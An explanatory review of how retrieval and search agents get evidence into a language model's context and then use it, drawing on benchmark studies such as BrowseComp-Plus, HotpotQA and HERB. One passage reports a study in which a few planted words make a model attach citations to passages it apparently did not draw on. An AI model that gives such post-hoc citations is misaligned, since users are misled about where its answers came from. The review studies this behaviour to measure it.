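# Does giving language-model agents the right evidence make their answers right? Evidence access and cross-document integration

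## What is the difference between having the evidence and using it?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words belong in a passage. Many systems that use these models to answer factual questions look up documents first. Evidence access means getting the text needed for the answer into the model's context, which is the text the model processes when it produces an answer. Evidence use means identifying the relevant part of that text, extracting facts from it, combining them and stating an answer. Both have to succeed, and a failure of either looks the same to the user, who gets a wrong answer or none.

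### Memory, retrieval and search

A model can answer a question without any documents because training stores some facts in its parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that training adjusts. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, illustrate this with T5, a Google model that learned by filling gaps in web text. One of their sample sentences dates Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth to January 1882, with some words missing. After training on such sentences, the model can answer a question about the year from the question alone. They compare this to a closed-book exam, so this kind of answer is called a closed-book answer. It can be out of date or a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because both training and the usual grading reward a plausible guess over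 admitting uncertainty.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a lookup before the answer. For the original system, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. A retriever turned the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), scored each passage by how well its vector matched the question's, and kept the top few. A second model then wrote the answer with the question and a passage joined together in its input. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a passage and $y$ an answer, the probability of an answer in one version of the system is roughly

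$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z).$$

The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage. The second is the probability that the model writes this answer given that passage. Access and use are therefore separate, since the retriever can give the most weight to the wrong passage, and the model can write a wrong answer even from the right one. In this version, the model receives each passage on its own, and the sum combines the results. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the prompt contains as many of the retrieved chunks as its length limit allows. The model can then relate facts from different chunks.

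In both of these designs, the fetching happens first and the model cannot affect it afterwards. A search agent, by contrast, is a language model that issues searches, opens documents and decides when to answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built an early search agent, *WebGPT*, from GPT-3. The model typed commands to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page or quote an extract. It began each step with a fresh context, so its only memory was a written summary of the browsing so far. When the browsing ended, it composed its answer from the question and the extracts it had quoted, so pages it had opened but not quoted were no longer available to it.

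More recent agents tend to keep a running history instead. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning and calls a tool, the result is added to the history, and the next turn starts from there. The agent needs only two tools, one that searches and returns a ranked list with short previews and another that opens a page. OpenAI's consumer version, announced in *Introducing deep research* (2025), runs this sort of process for 5 to 30 minutes per question and backtracks where necessary.

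### From question to answer

Suppose the answer is in one document among a hundred thousand. The search engine has to match that document to one of the agent's queries and rank it high enough to list it. Liu and Zhu's search tool returned five results per query. The one in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of agents on the open web, returned up to ten. Recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search has returned, measures how well the search engine has done this.

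Next the agent has to choose which documents to open, and it has little information to go on. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave their agents a title and a 500-character preview for each result. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, describe a commercial model that stopped at this step. In August 2026 they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

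Opening the page may not be enough, because the needed passage also has to enter the context. Pagadala and colleagues' tool cut every page at 6,000 characters, so the agent didn't see the rest. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lists a page's headings and lets the agent fetch a single section. This saves space, but the agent may choose the wrong section. A long preview can make opening the page unnecessary. Liu and Zhu's previews ran to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and may already contain the decisive sentence.

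Every step up to this point is part of access, including those that depend on the model's choices. "Access" refers only to whether the text reached the context, so a badly worded query that keeps the text out is an access failure, even though the mistake is the model's.

Once a model has the passage it needs, using it means picking it out from among distractors, which are passages that look relevant but don't help answer the question, and then extracting the fact. Extraction can take some inference, because the answer may not appear word for word even in what benchmarks call a gold document, one that annotators marked as containing or implying the correct answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many publications an author has. The gold document might be the author's web page, which lists the publications without stating the total,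 so the model has to count them.

If the answer needs facts from two or more passages, the model also has to combine them, which is called evidence integration. Integration is only part of using evidence, because a model can also get a question wrong when the answer lies in one sentence. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) distinguishes several failures: selecting only some of the required passages, selecting distractors, integrating the passages incompletely, and turning correctly identified evidence into the wrong form of answer.

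Agents work within limits, so the model eventually has to stop and answer. Pagadala and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of tool calls, then made one final request for an answer with the tools switched off. A model can also abstain, that is, decline to answer on the grounds that the evidence does not settle the question. Abstaining is correct if the evidence is inconclusive, but if the answer was in the context, the model has failed to use it.

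### Three documents, three questions

Here is an invented collection, small enough to follow every step.

- A council notice: "The council closed the Orsa Tunnel to lorries on 3 March, after Marta Velin's inspection found cracks in the lining."
- The staff page of an engineering firm, Tarn Structural, with two hundred names in alphabetical order. One entry reads: "Marta Velin, tunnel engineer. Joined in 2019 from Holm Associates."
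- A newspaper item from April: "Kelda Dairy has moved its milk from lorries to trains. Diesel prices have risen since January, but the dairy gave the lorry ban in the Orsa Tunnel as its reason."

"When did the council close the Orsa Tunnel to lorries?" needs the council notice and nothing else.

"Which firm employs the engineer who inspected the Orsa Tunnel?" is a multi-hop question, which the model answers by following a chain of facts, here from the notice to Marta Velin and from Velin to Tarn Structural. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, call the middle item, here Velin, the bridge entity. The staff page does not mention the tunnel, so a search for the tunnel's name is unlikely to find it. The agent has to learn Velin's name first and then search again.

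"What fault in the Orsa Tunnel put Kelda Dairy's milk on trains?" is a cross-theme question. Its answer, the cracks in the lining, depends on two sub-stories (the tunnel's safety and the dairy's deliveries) and on a stated link between them. *iAgentBench* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from questions of this type. Without the dairy's stated reason for the move, both stories remain in the right order, but diesel prices would explain the move just as well, so a model should abstain.

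This is arguably a chain too, from milk to ban to cracks, so the boundary is not sharp, but the steps are connected differently. Velin's name occurs in both documents, and matching it is almost enough to connect them. The dairy's reason is a causal claim, which the model has to keep separate from the rival explanation in the same sentence.

The question about the engineer's employer can fail at every stage:

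| Stage | Part of | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source found | Access | The agent searches only for "Orsa Tunnel", and the search engine does not match the staff page. |
| Source listed | Access | The agent searches for "Marta Velin". The staff page ranks ninth, and the tool returns five results. |
| Source opened | Access | The staff page is third in the list. The agent opens the first two results, both about a different Marta Velin, and gives up. |
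| Passage in context | Access | The agent opens the staff page, but the tool cuts it off at the letter M. |
| Facts extracted | Use | Velin's entry is in the context. The model takes Holm Associates, the former employer, for the present one. |
| Facts combined | Use (integration) | The model has extracted both facts but does not join them. It names the council, which published the notice, as the employer. |
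| Answer given | Use | The model's reasoning arrives at Tarn Structural, but it keeps searching until its budget runs out and returns nothing. |

A grader who looks only at the final answer marks all seven as failures, but they need different fixes. Pagadala and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that has told an employee the wrong refund rule. On a second try, it may not open the policy document, may read it and repeat the old answer, or may search until it has to stop. The employee is no better off each time, but whoever maintains the system would have to look at a different component.

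Liu and Zhu call a wrong or missing answer a retrieval gap if no gold document appeared in the agent's search results, and a utilization gap if at least one did. This is close to the distinction between access and use, but some utilization gaps are still failures of access. The staff page is the gold document for the question about the engineer, so the table's first two failures are retrieval gaps and the other five are utilization gaps. In two of those five, the search results included the staff page, but the model had no access to Velin's entry because it never reached the context.

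A second mismatch would arise if an agent found the staff page but not the council notice. It would have the gold document but only half of the chain, because nothing on the staff page connects Velin with the tunnel. Having "at least one gold document" is therefore a weaker condition than having "all the needed evidence", and studies that use these different conditions measure different things.

A supplied-evidence test skips the search stages. The experimenter puts the annotated evidence directly into the context (papers often call this the oracle condition) and checks the answer. As Xia points out, a correct answer may still come from what the model learned in training. If the training data included Tarn Structural's staff page, the model might name the firm without using any of the supplied text.

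### How researchers came to separate the two

Early tests made access trivial. In SQuAD, a widely used set of questions from 2016, the model received one paragraph with each question, and Yang and colleagues observed that it could answer most questions by matching them to a single sentence. In response, they built HotpotQA by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and collecting about 113,000 questions, most of which needed both paragraphs. In one version of the test, the model received the original pair shuffled among eight distractors; in the other, it had to find the pair among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The first version comes close to testing use alone, while the second tests access and use together. RAG and search agents then made retrieval part of the system under test, and engineers began to list what could fail. Barnett and colleagues drew seven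 failure points from three projects. Three concern access (the answer is not in the collection, ranks too low, or drops out before the prompt) and four concern use (the model does not extract the answer, or gives it in the wrong format, at the wrong level of detail or incompletely). Failures were harder to diagnose in agents on the live web, since nobody could say exactly what a search engine had made available on a given day. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by fixing a collection of 100,195 documents and having annotators verify the supporting documents for 830 questions. With those labels, Liu and Zhu could check every search an agent made against the documents it needed. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) makes finer distinctions for collections of multi-page documents, separating cases where the agent finds the wrong document, finds the right document but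 the wrong page, finds the right page but answers wrongly, or refuses to answer.

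## How can a test tell missing evidence from misused evidence?

Most evaluations of question-answering systems report one or more of three numbers: the share of answers that are right, the share of the relevant text that the search returned, and the overlap between the model's citations and the passages that annotators marked. All three are useful, but none shows whether the model got its answer from the evidence.

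### What accuracy, recall and citations leave open

A model's accuracy can reflect what it remembers from training as well as the evidence it is given. MuSiQue, a 2021 set of multi-hop questions, was intended to be unanswerable without the reference text. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26% F1 (a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) on these questions with no documents at all. If a system scores 50% with a search engine, half of that score might come from memory.

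Recall measures how much of the needed evidence the search retrieved, so it can't show whether the model used that evidence correctly. *DOTRAG* (2026) compared retrieval methods on questions whose answers are lists of items, then had a language model write out each list from the retrieved text. On three sets of single-step questions, a baseline method called VSS had the highest recall, yet the model's lists contained only 67%, 64% and 37% of the correct items. Recall is still useful for comparing systems. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that counting the needed facts in the retrieved text reliably predicts the quality of the final output, though complex or iterative pipelines can weaken the link. Search agents are iterative pipelines, and a correlation across many questions doesn't explain a particular wrong answer.

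A citation names the passage an answer supposedly came from, but a model can choose its answer first and attach a plausible source afterwards. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. Citations moved to the passage with the planted words 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% of the time on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better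 overall.

Khan and Bhuyan call these citations unfaithful. Their probe shows only that a few matching words can redirect a citation, not that the original citation was false. The first answer about the Joker may well have come from the Ledger article. Still, this result is enough to rule out treating citations as a record of what the model used. Citations can also be perfect when the answer is wrong, since a model can cite both passages needed for a two-step question and then combine them badly.

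### Four versions of the same question

Xia gets around this by asking a model the same question under four conditions. The model, the instructions and the scoring stay fixed, and only the accompanying text changes. For the question about which firm employs the engineer who inspected the Orsa Tunnel, the conditions would be:

- **No evidence.** The model gets the question alone.
- **Full context.** It gets the council notice and the staff page, mixed in with many passages that don't help.
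- **Retrieved evidence.** It gets the few passages that a search picks out of that same mixture, with the question as the query.
- **Supplied evidence.** It gets the notice and the staff page and nothing else.

Comparing the scores shows where the fault lies. If a model does well with supplied evidence but badly with the full context, it had the text it needed both times, so it had trouble finding or using that text among the rest. If it does well with the full context but badly with the retrieved passages, the search probably left something out. If it does just as well with no evidence, the test can't show much about evidence.

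To put a number on this, Xia calculates how much of the benefit of the evidence survives in a given condition. Let $S_{\text{no}}$ be the score with no evidence, $S_{\text{oracle}}$ the score with supplied evidence, and $S_c$ the score in the condition of interest, either full context or retrieved evidence. The recovered share is

$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}.$$

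The ratio is this model's actual gain from the evidence divided by the gain it would get if nothing interfered with its use of the evidence.

Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full context and 0.90 with supplied evidence. The first scores 0.10 with no evidence, so its share of the possible gain from evidence is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.625. The second scores 0.50 with no evidence, so its share is (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25. A table of full-context accuracy would not show this difference.

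The gain over the no-evidence score isn't enough by itself either. A gain of 0.30 is three quarters of the possible benefit if supplying the evidence would have added 0.40, but three eighths if it would have added 0.80.

The formula is invalid when $S_{\text{oracle}} \leq S_{\text{no}}$, because then the supplied evidence brought no benefit to recover. Xia sorted 200 HotpotQA questions into 38 groups and had to exclude eight to ten groups for this reason, depending on the model. Xia describes the excluded groups for three models, and all of them consisted of comparison questions. Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, scored 0.698 on its excluded groups both with and without the evidence. A likely reason is that comparison questions often name both candidates, so a guess has a good chance of being right. The recovered share therefore describes only the questions on which evidence helps, and Xia reports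 the plain scores for all questions alongside it.

A high recovered share doesn't mean that most answers are right, either. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model, given the passage containing the answer, matched the expected answer exactly only 14.6% of the time on questions classed as unknown to it. If the model also scored 14.6% with passages from its own search, its recovered share would be 1, even though it failed on about 85% of the questions.

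### What the four conditions revealed

Xia ran the protocol on five models that anyone can download, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and collected 18,000 answers. The questions came from three sources: 200 synthetic ones, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop collection. In the retrieved condition, a simple search that matches words passed on the three best chunks of text. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, show the pattern:

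| Questions | No evidence (F1) | Full context (F1) | Retrieved (F1) | Supplied (F1) | Share, full context | Share, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.583 | 0.981 |
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 | 0.906 | 0.639 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.186 | 0.549 | 0.378 | 0.774 | 0.610 | 0.381 |

(The shares don't follow exactly from the scores in the same row, because Xia computes them group by group, limits them to the range from 0 to 1 and averages over the valid groups.)

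All five models scored far higher on the synthetic questions with a few retrieved passages (0.845 to 0.995) than with the full context (0.514 to 0.729). On the two realistic sets, they scored higher with the full context. On HotpotQA, for example, they scored 0.649 to 0.744 with the full context and 0.552 to 0.592 with retrieved passages.

The search evidently found what the models needed for the synthetic questions but often missed it on HotpotQA, which would explain the reversal. On HotpotQA, the three chunks contained 63% of the annotated evidence and covered the chain of facts for only 54% of the questions. A single search using the words of the question tends to miss the second document, as with the engineer's staff page. So most of the loss from retrieval on HotpotQA seems to come from missing evidence.

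Better retrieval reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. When Xia supplied 16 chunks, chosen partly by meaning, Qwen2.5-14B's HotpotQA score with retrieval rose from 0.590 to 0.663, still below the 0.733 it reached when given all the material. Unlike an agent, the model in these set-ups couldn't search again after reading, so the results don't show how much a second query would recover.

The results on 2WikiMultiHopQA also suggest that the models failed to make full use of evidence they had. The full context contained all the annotated evidence, but Qwen2.5-14B recovered only 61% of that evidence's benefit.

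Xia also tried to identify the cause of each individual error, with less success. An automatic rule counted an error as a failure of integration if the model cited mostly the right passages but answered wrongly. Two people then labelled 300 errors without seeing the rule's labels, and settled their disagreements afterwards. The rule attributed 74 of the 300 errors to integration, while the people attributed only 16. They more often thought that the model had the right evidence but gave the wrong value, name or form of answer. The rule's labels matched their final labels for 154 of the 300 errors. Xia therefore relies on the scores and uses the labels only as a rough description, which seems right. The mismatch is also a reason to doubt automatic counts of "integration failures" that are based on citations.

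### The effect of length

Xia then made the synthetic inputs longer. A set of 3,200 questions combined four lengths with ten positions for the evidence, from the start of the input to the end. The share Qwen2.5-14B recovered fell from 0.999 with 4,000 tokens of context (4K) to 0.599 at 8K, 0.301 at 16K and 0.163 at 32K. With retrieved passages, the share stayed at 1.000 throughout. Qwen3-14B's share fell almost identically, and Gemma3-12B's fell from 0.791 to 0.157.

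Xia reads this as a growing failure to locate and use evidence in long inputs. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures could also mean that the model can read only about the last 5,000 tokens. The share multiplied by the input length barely changes, from about 4,800 tokens at 8K and 16K to 5,200 at 32K. The results by position also fit this explanation. At 32K, the model recovered almost nothing when the evidence was in the first eight tenths of the input, 0.431 when it was in the ninth tenth and 1.000 when it was in the last.

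A model might behave like this because it uses only the end of a long input. The software running it might also have cut off the beginning, in which case the evidence never reached the context and the failure was one of access. This is only a suspicion, because Xia set the software's limit to 32,768 tokens, which should have left plenty of room at 8K and 16K. Counting the tokens each model received would show whether this happened. If the software did cut the input, that also weakens the full-context result on the shorter synthetic questions, some of which ran to 16K. It would matter much less for HotpotQA, where the models recovered most of the benefit from the full context.

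Either way, the drop at 32K shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems. The models Xia tested have between 8 and 24 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, and Xia switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning to keep the output format uniform. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on synthetic inputs of 128K tokens. The leading models did quite well on several basic tasks, and their scores collapsed only as the tasks got harder. For models of that class, length alone seems to matter less than the difficulty of the task.

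### What agents answer when the evidence is gone

The no-evidence condition matters because models can answer some questions without documents. On HotpotQA, Xia's models scored between a third and a half as high without documents as with the full context. The problem is at least as serious for search agents, because people build hard search benchmarks from public facts and keep using them while newer models learn more of those facts.

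*LiveBrowseComp* measured this with BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed collection comes with labels for the documents that support each answer. In one condition, six models answered with no tools. In the other, they could search an index from which the experimenters had removed every evidence and gold document, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right.

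Without tools, the six models solved 26.1% of the questions on average. With a search engine that could no longer return the labelled evidence, they averaged 6.2%, and every model did worse than it had without tools. MiniMax M2.5, the best model without tools, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

The 44.5% figure matters most for interpreting benchmark scores, because a model that can solve that share of a search benchmark from memory could get much of its score by guessing an answer and then searching for confirmation.

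*LiveBrowseComp* takes the drop to 6.2% as a sign that agents depend on such confirmation and that unhelpful results pull them away from answers they already know. This is plausible, but the two conditions also differ in their instructions. The closed-book instructions told models to make their "best educated guess" and commit to it, while the default instructions for the search agents asked for cross-checked research and warned against unsupported speculation. A search agent that follows its instructions and finds no support has a good reason not to guess, but the scoring counts its abstention as a failure. Some of the drop may therefore reflect caution, and the experiment can't separate this from distraction.

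The gap between the two conditions also complicates the choice of $S_{\text{no}}$ for an agent. A hypothetical agent that scores 60% with normal search and 90% with supplied evidence would have a recovered share of 0.53 if the baseline is the closed-book score of 26.1%, but 0.64 if it is the blocked-search score of 6.2%. The closed-book score is probably the better estimate of how well the model answers from memory, while the blocked-search score is closer to how the same agent would perform if its search failed, so a study has to state which baseline it used.

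Another option is to write questions that no model can answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the 90 days before its construction. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models tested scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on the original BrowseComp. People who tried questions from both sets solved about the same proportion of each, 31% and 30%, which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder. Recent and obscure pages may still be harder for a search engine to return, and the tests used only one search service.

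Gu and colleagues instead keep models from relying on memory by renaming people and places. They generate two collections of documents with identical facts and structure. One uses real names, while in the other Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Knowing about the real Hinton doesn't help with the renamed collection, so scores without the documents should be close to zero. Models did better on the real names, as expected, and they kept some of that advantage even when they could retrieve the documents. Memory therefore also helps a model work with evidence, and subtracting the no-evidence score doesn't remove all of memory's contribution.

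### Why supplied evidence is not a ceiling

A model can score higher with retrieved passages than with supplied evidence, so the supplied-evidence score is not the best it could do. In the synthetic row of the table above, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.975 with retrieved passages and 0.903 with the annotated evidence alone. The recovered share is therefore 1.079 before Xia limits the values to 1. The annotators' selection can leave out a neighbouring sentence, another name for the same person or a second statement of the fact. Any of these might help the model, and a retrieved chunk may include them.

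*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how incomplete such annotations are in two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. One question asks for the largest percentage of voters on record who thought a campaign had involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The annotation points to a chart on page 7, but the same figure, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and twice on page 34. In one benchmark, about 20% of the questions had at least one such copy outside the annotated evidence. In the other, an unmarked passage was enough to supply a needed fact for 28% of the questions. For 9 of the 196 questions in this second benchmark, only unmarked passages supported one of the required facts, so a model given just the annotated evidence would lack a fact it needed. A language model produced most of the labels behind these counts, but two human reviewers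 checked a sample and found that, if anything, it had missed copies.

Copies also spoil tests that remove evidence. Yuan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose evidence also appeared elsewhere in the document. When they hid only the annotated location, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still got 94% right, but when they hid every copy they had found, it got 53% right. This comparison covers only 32 questions. The three smaller models they tried showed drops of a similar size. A tester who hid only the annotated location would have wrongly concluded that the answers didn't depend on the document. The remaining 53% might come from memory, inference or copies that nobody found. The same doubt applies to the 6.2% in *LiveBrowseComp*'s blocked condition, since removing all labelled evidence removes all evidence only if the labels are complete.

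Gold labels become a less reliable sign of missing evidence as search improves. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, gave 858 conversational questions to four retrieval systems of increasing quality and looked at the cases where the top five results included no gold document. The results contained the answer anyway in 28% of these cases with the weakest system and 72% with the strongest. The language models that judged this disagreed about the exact percentages, but all found the same trend. A test of actual answering also supports the finding. When the main judge had found the answer in a set without gold documents, a small model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly, against 1% when it had no documents and instructions to abstain.

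Part of the effect comes from how the benchmark's creators built its collection, which includes many near-miss documents gathered for the same questions. On a second benchmark, with human annotations, the assumption that no gold document means no answer was still right only 72% of the time at first, and 50% as retrieval improved. Any study that sorts an agent's errors by whether a gold document appeared in its search results, as Liu and Zhu do, may therefore mistake a failure to use a good but unlabelled document for a retrieval gap.

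*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) ensures that the model has access to at least one document containing the answer by inserting one into every set of results. The model can still get the answer from memory or from another document in the set.

Even with good annotations, the experimenter has to decide which documents to supply. BrowseComp-Plus has an average of 6.1 relevant documents per question, of which 2.9 are gold documents. Supplying only the gold documents can leave out the middle of a chain of evidence.

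## How far does accuracy rise when all the needed documents are supplied?

BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with 830 questions and a fixed document collection, provides the strongest evidence that access to the right documents is nearly enough. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, searched the collection itself, it answered 14.58% of the questions correctly using BM25, a long-established search method that matches words, and 35.42% using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a better retriever that compares vectors. When Chen and colleagues instead put every document that annotators had marked as evidence into the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% correctly.

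GPT-4.1 answered 536 questions incorrectly when it searched with the better retriever, and 54 when it was given the needed documents. With those documents, it also did far better than the study's strongest search agent, GPT-5. GPT-5 is a more capable model, but it scored 70.12% when it had to search with the same retriever.

The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, rose from 10.36% with its own searches to 83.25% with the documents supplied. The first score is low partly because the model averaged fewer than one search per question, although its instructions told it to use the search tool. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points with its own searches and by 10 points with the documents supplied.

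Annotators checked all 54 of GPT-4.1's remaining errors and confirmed that the documents contained the evidence it needed, so these are failures to use evidence. Qwen3-32B gave 139 wrong answers. For 50 of them, the documents were too long for the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, so these are still failures of access. On the other 89, about 11% of all questions, the model had the evidence and answered incorrectly.

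About 8 points of GPT-4.1's 58-point rise seem to come from access to more of each document rather than from better search results. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, while the supplied documents were complete. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's score with its own searches rose from 35.42% to 43.61%. Memory probably explains little of the 58-point rise, because the model could draw on it in both conditions.

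### Why BrowseComp questions reward access

The questions in BrowseComp-Plus come from BrowseComp and were written to have answers that are hard to find but short and easy to check. One example asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humour, and had a television show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. No single clue is distinctive enough to search for, so an agent may have to go through many candidates. If the agent is given a page about the right character, it only has to check the clues.

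The evidence documents are hard to retrieve. When Chen and colleagues used each full question as a search query, the top five results from the best retriever contained 14.5% of them, and the top five from BM25 contained 1.2%.

Supplying only the needed documents also removes most of the plausible wrong candidates. The full collection contains an average of 76 misleading documents per question, which the researchers gathered by splitting each question into simpler ones and searching the web for those. Without them, a model that receives six documents, several about the same obscure person, can make a good guess at the answer before checking any clues. The 93.49% is therefore the accuracy when the model has to neither search nor choose between candidates. Mixing the evidence with the misleading documents, much like Xia's full-context condition, could separate the effects of these two tasks.

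How Chen and colleagues selected their questions also matters. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with answers but no sources. The researchers gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed on 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because one or more of the pages wouldn't download. Annotators then checked the remaining 1,005, marking the text that supported each clue and deciding whether the documents together would let a person answer the whole question. If not, they spent at least 20 minutes searching before giving up. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours and left 830 questions.

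The rejected questions included 42 that required distances from Google Maps and 13 with an ambiguous answer. One ambiguous question asked for the username of a story's author, but the forum credited three usernames. The team also found questions that were wrong, such as one that confused a book's author with an actor of the same name.

These rules sensibly help make the benchmark's labels reliable, but they also make a high score likely when the evidence is supplied. A careful person could answer every remaining question from the supplied documents. People also ask research questions that have inconclusive sources or several defensible answers, but the benchmark excludes them. So the result shows that GPT-4.1 can answer nearly all questions of a kind known to be answerable from a handful of text documents.

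### The same questions with translated evidence

In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other models, then used GPT-5.4 to translate the evidence documents into 11 languages, including French, Japanese, Wolof and Zulu. They kept the questions and expected answers in English. In one version, all the evidence for a question was in the same language. In the other, the documents were spread randomly across 12 languages, including English.

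| Model | Own searches, original documents | Supplied, original | Supplied, mixed languages | Supplied, one language per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.89% | 90.36% | 81.20% | 77.59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.07% | 94.70% | 89.52% | 85.28% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.55% | 93.86% | 90.00% | 89.16% |

On the original documents, supplying the evidence raised the three open models' accuracy by 55.3 to 57.5 points, almost the same as GPT-4.1's gain. A different model graded their answers, so the earlier result wasn't specific to GPT-4.1 or its grader.

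Translating the documents then lowered accuracy by 3.9 to 12.8 points, even though the models still had all the evidence. This measures evidence use more cleanly than the comparison with search, because only the language of the documents changed. It slightly understates the loss from translation, since about one question in twelve kept its English evidence in the version with one language per question.

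Bad translations could explain some of the loss. Bilingual reviewers rated 200 documents in each language, and the average score was above 4 out of 5 in every language, but they found the Yoruba and Zulu translations less accurate than the French and Spanish ones. Still, Qwen3.6 correctly answered 94% of the questions with Yoruba evidence and only 74% of those with Japanese evidence, although the reviewers rated the Japanese translations higher. The other two models also did badly on Japanese. The models may have trouble reading Japanese or matching Japanese versions of names to English ones. Chance may also explain the result. Each language had its own 69 or 70 questions, so the Japanese set may have been harder, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

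The averages over groups of languages are more reliable. With supplied evidence, Qwen3.6 scored 87.32% on the four African languages and 89.67% on the seven more widely used ones. When it had to search, it scored 10.87% and 18.39%. So most of the extra difficulty with the African languages came from finding the evidence.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models struggled because the question was in English and the evidence was in another language. When they translated the question and instructions into the language of the documents too, accuracy fell further, from 77.59% to 71.67% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.28% to 79.90% for GPT-OSS-120B. Switching languages is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The models seem to be worse at reading evidence in some languages, and to have further trouble following instructions in them.

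### Company records

The gap is larger on HERB, a benchmark built around a simulated software company (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*). The company has 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 records, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and proposed code changes. The researchers wrote 41 question templates, then had language models generate records containing the answers, along with a good deal of irrelevant activity. The benchmark has 815 answerable questions.

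A typical question asks for the employee IDs of the author and reviewers of a product's requirements document. To answer it, a model has to find the document and its author, go through chats and meetings to see who gave feedback, and match each name to an ID, though some employees share a name.

Choubey and colleagues tested the same models with progressively less to search through:

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
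|---|---|---|---|
| Its own searches of all records | 25.41 | 32.96 | 25.32 |
| Its own searches of one product's records | 41.86 | 43.41 | 35.27 |
| All of one product's records | 76.55 | 38.84 | 18.20 |
| The exact evidence for the question | 85.76 | 61.73 | 70.07 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained most when it was given all the records for a product and no longer had to search. It did well even though those records contain roughly 16 times as much text as the exact evidence, and it scored only 9 points higher with the evidence alone. Llama-3.1-405B did worse with all the records than with its own searches, but gained 52 points when the researchers removed the irrelevant ones, so having the evidence somewhere in a long input helped it little.

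Given the exact evidence, Gemini scored highest of the eight models tested, with 85.76 out of 100. This score is an average over four types of question and includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of questions Gemini got right. For questions about content, such as which features a team discussed and never built, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 100. The other questions were scored with F1, which would give about 89 to a model that named four of a document's five reviewers and nobody else. Gemini scored zero on 71 of the 815 questions (9%), so part of the missing 14 points comes from answers that were partly right.

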